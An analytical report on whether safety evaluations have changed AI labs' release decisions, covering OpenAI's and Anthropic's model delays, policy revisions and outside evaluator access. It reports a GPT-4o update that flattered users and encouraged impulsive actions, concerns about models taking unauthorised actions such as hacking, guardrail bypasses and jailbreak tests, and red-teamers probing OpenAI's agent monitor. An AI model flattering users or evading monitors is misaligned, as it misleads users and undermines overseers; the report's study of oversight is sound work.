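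But waiting had also become more expensive for OpenAI, because Anthropic's stock market debut was days away and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests, an outsider cannot tell whether the model had improved enough to meet the September standard or OpenAI had lowered the standard.

The delay may have done OpenAI little harm. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If OpenAI already expected in September to have a better and cheaper model by November, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than it appeared. Internal forecasts from August or September would show whether OpenAI expected this.

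The November system card also contains a smaller example of influence. OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing the models become less resistant to jailbreaks. It could make this change without giving up the launch, much as American cities changed the wording of letters they were already sending.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

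In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing its skill at attacking computer systems. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, 99 percent of them still unrepaired, according to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. The model also produced a working attack on the Firefox web browser in 72 percent of attempts, compared with less than 1 percent for Anthropic's previous model.

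Anthropic limited access to the model to about 50 organisations. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, coordinated their work in a programme called Project Glasswing. Companies with access could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before others had anything similar. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic held the model back "partly" because it considered the model too dangerous to release, so the company may also have had other reasons.

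A shortage of computing power is one possible reason for limiting the release to fifty organisations. A very large model uses a lot of computing power for each answer, and Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve millions of people. Its offer of $100 million in access credits is slight evidence against this explanation, because the company was willing to give away a good deal of computing power. But the credits average only $2 million per organisation, and Anthropic could have provided them while still being unable to serve the public.

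The cyber results explain the choice of partners better than cost alone does. A company rationing an expensive model would probably sell access to whoever paid most, whereas Project Glasswing brought together organisations with widely used software to protect. The two groups overlap, however, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon are also among the richest customers a developer could have. Anthropic's capacity plans from before the cyber tests would be the strongest evidence of why the release was limited. If those plans already included a limited release in April, the test results may have been only the public explanation for it.

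Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a third motive when he called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing" (quoted in Hashim, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). His opinion is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives because he runs its closest competitor, and the announcement could be good marketing even if the danger is real. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written after a trial of the later public version, was more sympathetic and accepted that the models' security skills could justify a cautious roll-out.

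In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists their targets as cybersecurity, biology research and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

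The addition of new classifiers is consistent with Anthropic's account that it waited until it had suitable safeguards. Cost could also explain the wait, since Anthropic might have obtained more chips or made the model cheaper to run between April and June. It would probably have added classifiers to a public release whatever the reason for the wait.

Anthropic changed its approach after users criticised it for quietly downgrading certain requests, and Stratechery's writer reported that people had apparently bypassed the guardrails shortly after the release. On 12 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic had concluded from its own evaluations that a general release was acceptable,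 but the government overrode part of that decision within days.

Two weeks later, OpenAI began a limited release much like that of Mythos Preview, giving a small group of trusted partners access first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives a different reason, saying that the company wanted broad access but started with a preview at the U.S. government's request. The government may have relied on evaluations when it made the request. If so, they influenced the release through an authority outside the company.

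### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was holding back its latest model. In an essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he explained that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Like OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, the tests he cited covered the safeguards and not only the model.

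Anthropic delayed the public release by six weeks and limited its own staff's use of the model. Better misuse classifiers alone would not justify full internal use, because the company was also concerned that the model might take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had restricted a model internally while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He mentioned pushing back "some model launches", so more than one launch was apparently delayed.

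All of this is Amodei's account, in an essay that also argued for new laws requiring developers to pause training or deployment until they had suitable safeguards. He described Anthropic's approach as "showing by example" that responsible practices are possible. Announcing a delay supported that argument and could put pressure on competitors to follow, and it would have done so even if the model had been late for ordinary technical reasons.

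The limit on staff use is harder to explain as publicity. A company that only wanted to look careful could have delayed the public launch and let its engineers keep using the model without outsiders noticing. By restricting staff too, Anthropic gave up some of the model's help with its own research. Amodei does not say in the quoted part of his essay how strict the limits were, so it is unclear how much help the company gave up.

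Unlike the other cases, this one can still be tested. The six-week delay ends on 11 January 2027, though Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. If the classifiers were the real reason for the delay, Anthropic should be able to report how often they failed in November and how often they fail at launch. His explanation would be more credible if Anthropic delayed again because the classifiers still fell short, and less credible if it launched on schedule without reporting any improvement, since it might have planned the January date all along.

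Anthropic has also given METR and other outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models. People with such access may be able to compare the public explanation with what staff discussed at the time.

### Dangers that tests could not rule out

Developers can also add safeguards to a release because tests have not ruled out a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which its framework required for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had not established that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model.

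That judgement was based partly on an uplift study in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, participants with access to Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, a smaller model, on the same day as Opus 4 but applied the stronger protections only to Opus 4.

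The protections included classifiers that blocked dangerous biology answers as the model produced them, and tighter security against theft of the model, although Anthropic had loosened one of its security requirements shortly before the release. This is one of the better-documented cases because Anthropic had a written rule and reached different outcomes for two models on the same day. It still doesn't show that the final tests determined those outcomes. Sonnet 4 was less capable in general, and Anthropic would have expected it to need less protection even without an uplift study.

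Anthropic had also begun preparing before the Opus 4 results arrived. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned that its next model might well need the stronger protections. Much of the influence may therefore have come from tests of the earlier model, because they gave engineers several months to build classifiers. If Anthropic had started only after the final results in May, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it without protections its framework required.

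In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities, so it slowed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its work on the model but said it would eventually release it. OpenAI then strengthened the model's safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it would set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It also planned to limit access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

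The improved refusal rate shows that OpenAI did substantial work on cyber safeguards, but not how much of that work resulted from the alarming tests, because the company was already training each new model to resist jailbreaks. In both cases, at least by the developer's account, uncertain results led to more protection. If a developer instead required proof of danger before acting, an inconclusive test would change nothing.

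### OpenAI's open-weight model

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the trained numbers inside it), anyone can download and retrain the model, and the developer cannot take it back. On 11 July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which the company had planned to publish the following week. He said OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

OpenAI delayed the model to allow time for testing, not in response to any publicly known alarming result. The obvious alternative explanation is competition. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2 in the same week, and OpenAI might have wanted to improve its own model before people compared them. A record of what OpenAI's engineers worked on in late July could help to distinguish the two explanations. If they were mostly improving the model's general performance,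 that would point to competition rather than testing.

In an unusual safety test, OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss model on biology and cybersecurity tasks, as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI reported that even the retrained version stayed below its threshold for high capability, and it published the model's weights on 5 August. This result supported the release, though a worse one could have stopped it. The evaluation changed the timing of the release but, as far as outsiders can tell, nothing else about the decision.

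Outside reviewers had a more visible effect on the test itself. OpenAI asked experts from METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and elsewhere to criticise its method before publication. They made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 as highly urgent, according to the company's model card.

| | Recommendations | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly urgent | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 2 | 8 |
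| Total | 22 | 11 | 11 |

OpenAI adopted three-quarters of the highly urgent recommendations and a fifth of the rest. Among other changes, it added training data on finding faults in laboratory protocols, created a test of that skill from material the model would not have seen, and updated a virology test to the latest version. It also clarified its assumptions about how much money and expertise an attacker would have.

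Few developers have given outsiders anything so easy to count. The reviewers' advice existed separately from OpenAI's response to it, as comments on a draft environmental impact statement (EIS) do from the final version. But the table records influence on an evaluation, not directly on a release. The total also counts a small correction to the report the same as a new experiment, and the most useful suggestion might have been among the 11 that OpenAI did not adopt.

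### The unreleased model in Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it called only "Model 2". Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, work with AI agents and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was more capable than the company's released models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year.

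Commentators could only guess why Anthropic held back Model 2. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how far a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work, considered it too dangerous for the public, or worried that it would speed up competitors. He also cites the relatively low uptake of Fable 5 as a reason to hold back such a model.

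How much evaluations influenced the decision depends on which explanation is right. If Anthropic built Model 2 for its own researchers, it may never have planned a release for the tests to stop. If it meant to sell the model and changed its mind after a dangerous result, the evaluation had a strong influence. If it held the model back to keep a commercial advantage, an evaluation might have contributed by showing how valuable the model was, but that has little to do with safety. In any case, any danger did not stop Anthropic from using the model heavily itself, which exposed its employees, and the AI systems they were building with the model's help, to whatever risks it carried.

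### How strong the cases are

Each grade below reflects how hard it would be to explain the decision without the evaluation. The grade is higher if a written rule or launch plan existed before the result, or if the company treated a similar model differently. It is lower if a commercial or political motive is plausible.

| Case | Best evidence of influence | Main reason for doubt | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
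| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Written rule; Sonnet 4 released the same day without them | Preparations began before the final tests | Moderate to strong |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October launch; GPT-6.1 Sol went ahead | No published scores; intense public pressure | Moderate to strong |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | Large jump in cyber results; access for software makers | It may have been too costly to serve widely | Moderate |
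| Slower release of GPT-6 Astra | Named danger, followed by stronger cyber safeguards | Unclear what OpenAI would have done anyway | Moderate |
| Anthropic's November 2026 delay | Specific fault; limits on staff as well as customers | Announced in a political essay; outcome still open | Moderate for now |
| Delay of OpenAI's open-weight model | New tests, and changes that reviewers had asked for | Competition; the release itself went ahead | Moderate for timing, weak for the release |
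| Model 2 | None | No stated reason | Cannot be graded |

None of the cases gets the highest grade, because none has a document written before the decision that weighs the test result against the alternatives. An internal message showing that executives chose to give up the October launch because of the honesty tests would move GPT-6.1 Astra to the top of the table, while a September forecast that GPT-6.2 Astra would make it obsolete within weeks would move it down. OpenAI presumably holds any such records.

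The table is also a poor guide to how often evaluations change releases. Companies have more reason to announce a delay that makes them look responsible than a launch that went ahead despite an objection, and the table omits models that engineers quietly retrained after a bad test.

These cases show that developers sometimes give something up after a worrying evaluation, unless the companies invented their reasons or would have made the same decisions anyway. But the losses that outsiders can measure were mostly temporary. OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within two months, and Anthropic offered a Mythos-class model to the public after a similar wait. Barez, who welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made" and that such decisions should not depend on a voluntary process inside the company.

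## Releases that went ahead despite warnings, short testing or changed rules

Developers have also released models after an evaluation gave them a reason to wait, or before evaluators had time to find one. The losses from delay explain some of these decisions, as in the worked example. But in several documented cases, the warning was vague, the testing was hurried, or the company had changed the rule that a bad result would have triggered. This let the company go ahead without openly deciding that the launch mattered more than the risk.

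### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

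OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which appeared that Friday, describes the evidence the company had before the launch.

| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Too narrow to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Measured what users preferred |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
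| Safety evaluations | Nothing that stopped the launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process included no test for it, so the only grounds for holding back the update were the testers' impressions. The company launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions.

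The user trial was also poor evidence about sycophancy. OpenAI had added a reward to the update's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial used the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences between answers. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on these measures, so the good result was little reason to dismiss the testers' concern.

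The testers' warning may still have looked weak at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it does not report how often testers had felt that something was off about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had felt this way each time, OpenAI would have learned little from their impression of this one.

This is OpenAI's own account, but it is more credible than most company statements about evaluations because it makes the company look bad. OpenAI could have blamed the whole episode on a missing test without mentioning the testers.

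### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Before the rollback, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches. It then promised to treat these faults, along with unreliability and problems of personality, as reasons to stop a launch. It said it would do so even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to:

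- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some models before launch;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The testers' warning had a delayed influence, because it helped to change the rules for later launches but did not change the April one. The public failure probably mattered more than the warning. OpenAI would almost certainly have added a sycophancy test after the rollback even if no tester had noticed anything. But the warning gave OpenAI a reason to trust testers' judgement over user ratings the next time the two disagreed. If the update had caused no trouble, OpenAI might have concluded that it should trust the ratings instead.

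A promise about future launches is evidence of influence only if the company keeps it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra almost 17 months later, partly over honesty with users, which is consistent with this promise. By then, however, the company had other reasons to take such faults seriously.

### Testing squeezed by a launch date

A few days before the rollback, an OpenAI employee wrote on X that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI had also hurried the original GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. The Washington Post described its testing that July in a story that the Sun Journal reprinted.

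OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the staff who tested for catastrophic risks had to fit their work into one week. The launch was the first big test of the company's new safety framework. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three people told the Post that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

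OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A spokesperson said that the company had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. A member of the testing team, whom the Post did not name, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it".

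The party is weak evidence that the tests could not have changed anything, since companies often plan events that they may have to cancel. The tester's account of a fallback plan is more useful. In April, the tester and company leaders had agreed that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Executives would then have had less reason to ignore an alarming result, because they could have kept the launch date by releasing a somewhat weaker model. But OpenAI would have launched some version of GPT-4o in May either way, so the tests could only have affected which one.

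Short testing weakens an evaluation even when executives are ready to act on it. Testers find fewer problems in a week than in a month. OpenAI's testers had also warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results. In the worked example, a test that caught half as many unsafe models lost most of its value. But many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and if they were right, longer testing would have led to the same decision.

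In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one called the change "reckless". When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

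*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people told the Financial Times that testing had become not only faster but also less thorough, with fewer resources. Automating work that people used to do by hand could make testing faster without making it worse, but automation alone would not explain why testing was less thorough and had fewer resources.

### Late safety reports, and practice in 2026

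Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship model, in the spring of 2025 and did not publish a safety report until weeks later. The first version of the report, published in April, had few details, according to Obsolete. Google may have finished testing before the release and taken longer to write up the results, in which case the tests could still have influenced its decision. But outsiders could not object to the results, or to gaps in the testing, until people were already using the model.

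All these reports are from 2024 and 2025 and may not describe current practice. Developers rarely publish how many days their testers had, so it is hard to tell whether testers have more time in 2026. There is better evidence on whether testing comes before deployment. OpenAI describes a blocking alignment evaluation before staff use a model, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to hold back models that autumn suggest that at least some tests now finish early enough to stop a public launch.

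Outside review can still come too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires outside review of its regular risk reports in some circumstances. In the version that took effect in February, reviewers receive a report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the company may have acted on it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review before the board's own. It also allows itself 30 days to publish a discussion after it determines that a model it uses internally poses significant extra risks.

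### Changes to Anthropic's rules before Claude Opus 4

Even a thorough and timely test may have no effect if the company changes what follows from the result. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times. The main changes that loosened a requirement are:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments, instead of three | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
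| 31 March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels |
| 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Theft by a few employees adds little to the relevant risks |
| 24 February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | A pause by one company could make the world less safe |

Anthropic's October 2024 revision followed a minor breach. The company had completed a round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It disclosed both facts, said the risk was minimal, and extended the interval between evaluations. Giving testers more time may well have improved the tests, so loosening a rule does not necessarily weaken the safeguard.

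The two changes in 2025 attracted more criticism because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the AI Safety Level 3 standard, on 22 May. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete pointed out that the company had reached the third level without publishing the detailed "warning sign" tests for the fourth.

Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated, that the current one did define capability thresholds for the fourth level, and that any change needed the board's approval. The company had also disclosed in the policy's changelog that it was dropping the promise. But the short summary of that revision on Anthropic's website lists only additions, so someone who relied on it would not have learned of the removal.

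The change of 14 May was closer to the release and affected a safeguard that Opus 4 had to have. The security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "minor revision" in its list of versions. The company argued that widespread dangerous use of its models was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. The first argument is weaker if a thief publishes the stolen model, because anyone could then use it without safeguards.

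How much the revision mattered depends on Anthropic's security in early May. If it already met the old standard, the company could have released Opus 4 on the same day without the revision. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to delay the model, find temporary protections or break its own rule. A security assessment from before 14 May would help to settle the question. The timing of the revision is not enough to settle it, because a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time is also likely to notice which parts it considers unnecessary.

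Like Anthropic, OpenAI revised its rules that spring. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported in April that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Once a framework stops covering a risk, even alarming test results for that risk cannot block a release under the framework.

### The end of Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment

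Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. From October 2024, an escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, kept the existing protections but turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. In it, Anthropic promises delay only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could double the pace of AI progress.

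| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has the lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches them |
| Competitors have such models and weak safety measures | No delay |

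Under these rules, the same test result could require Anthropic to delay a model if the company is well ahead of its competitors, but not if the race is close. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, must approve the risk report.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by the time such trials ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain evidence was unlikely to do that,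 and American politics had turned towards competition and growth. Some of the protections it expected to need might be impossible for one company to achieve.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

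A strict rule can also distort the evaluation it depends on. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that declaring a high threshold crossed would have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company therefore had an incentive to find that its models had not crossed the threshold. Removing those consequences may make risk assessments more honest, but it also gives them less influence over release decisions.

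On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks after the announcement, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

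This looks like a company changing a rule just before it would have applied, but other facts complicate that reading. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its finding, although the threshold did not require one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. But he could have foreseen the difficulty that early, so the approaching thresholds may still have been the reason for the change.

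Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier exchange, the employee Evan Hubinger had called the conditions for a pause "very clear". Thezvi argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them makes future trust and coordination harder. Habryka and thezvi nonetheless think the old policy was unworkable. Both would rather Anthropic abandon it openly than break it silently, but they want the company to face consequences for having made the promise.

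Williams and Freund were also critical at first, mainly because dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new risk reports and the public list of safety goals, although Anthropic still sets those goals and mostly judges its own progress. In October 2026 it marked one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, as complete almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company does not have to delay a model if it misses a goal.

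Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy. If they were right, the revision changed the company's stated policy more than its likely behavior. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it delayed a model even though the old commitment was no longer in force. A researcher could check whether the revision allowed any release that the old policy would have stopped by applying the old thresholds to each later model's results.

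### Why these cases give no rate

Comparing the number of releases that companies held back with the number that went ahead despite a warning would not reliably show how often evaluations work. Outsiders learn about the two groups in different ways, and most cases in either group probably never become public.

The public usually learns that a company overrode a warning because something went wrong or someone disclosed it. OpenAI would have had little reason to mention its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update if the update had not failed publicly. Users could recognise flattery within days, but a model that gives slightly better advice on making a weapon might cause no visible harm for years, or ever. If a company released such a model despite its testers' warnings, only a leak would reveal them.

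A warning that a company heeded may be even harder for outsiders to detect. If engineers retrain a model in March because of a bad result in February, customers see only a normal launch in May. Companies can publicise such decisions when it suits them. In October 2026, Dario Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic with a list of costly safety decisions, which thezvi reproduces. Amodei wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. This gave outsiders a start date for the delay, but the date came from the company while it was defending its record.

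A count could be misleading. Suppose a developer receives 100 serious warnings, heeds 80 and overrides 20. The table shows what outsiders would see under two patterns of disclosure.

| What becomes public | Heeded warnings known | Overridden warnings known | Share of known warnings overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of heeded and 40% of overridden warnings | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 20% of heeded and 10% of overridden warnings | 16 | 2 | 11% |

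The developer overrides a fifth of its warnings in both rows. A researcher would need to know the disclosure rates to correct the count, and estimating those rates requires a complete list of warnings, which outsiders don't have. Collecting more news reports would not solve this, because the same process would select the new cases too.

The bias also differs between companies. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks despite confidentiality agreements. Anthropic promises in its 2026 policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. If such protections work, more overridden warnings will become known, and a company that lets its staff speak could look worse than one that overrides just as many warnings but whose staff stay silent.

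## What outsiders with internal access can establish

Outsiders would need internal access to get a complete list of warnings and a record of what executives did about them. Even inside the company, executives rarely decide on a release at a single moment. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A bad evaluation result for Model 2 might have changed how engineers trained Model 4, or which safeguards the company put on a smaller model it was about to sell. The company might not have recorded either change as a decision about Model 2.

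Internal use can also come long before any public decision. In October, models that customers could not buy were speeding up Anthropic's research. The company supplements its Responsible Scaling Policy with a "frontier compliance framework", which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

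Developers have good reasons to keep records confidential, since details of how they train models would help competitors and thieves. Reviewers can be targets too. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But confidentiality also lets a company decide which of its choices outsiders can examine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report.

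### Anthropic's three tiers of access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company with much the same access as its own staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers for outside evaluators.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
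| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, apart from redactions |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | The same as tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic gives METR's team company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic, a French technology site. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other developers.

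Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction is unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, cannot see the embedded team's work.

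The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

These terms were negotiated. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

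### Access to risk evidence and access to launch decisions

The published terms concern evidence about risk. As CNA and Clubic describe them, they neither guarantee nor exclude access to executives' discussions about whether to launch a model. METR may publish on Anthropic's "practices", which could include how it makes launch decisions, so the terms don't prevent the team from studying them.

It is less clear whether the team could get the records. Suppose a test in March shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, and the company launches it in April with an extra filter. METR's staff could read the test report and ask the people who ran the test what they recommended. But if Amodei and the head of sales set the launch date in a meeting that the risk assessment teams did not attend, METR's staff might not be able to see the notes, even with access equivalent to those teams'.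 If a lawyer advised on the launch, some of the most revealing messages could be legally privileged.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on reviewers' access. Private interviews would help most in a case like this one, because an engineer could tell reviewers, without a manager listening, that the filter had been planned since January.

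OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The outside work OpenAI has already allowed was narrower. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, it answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

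In 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training, when the work began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. Outsiders therefore documented OpenAI's internal practice before it changed, but OpenAI may already have been planning to extend its monitoring. Only its engineering records from before the test would show whether it was.

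### What METR could check in a risk report

METR's earlier reviews show in more detail what a reviewer can verify. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software.

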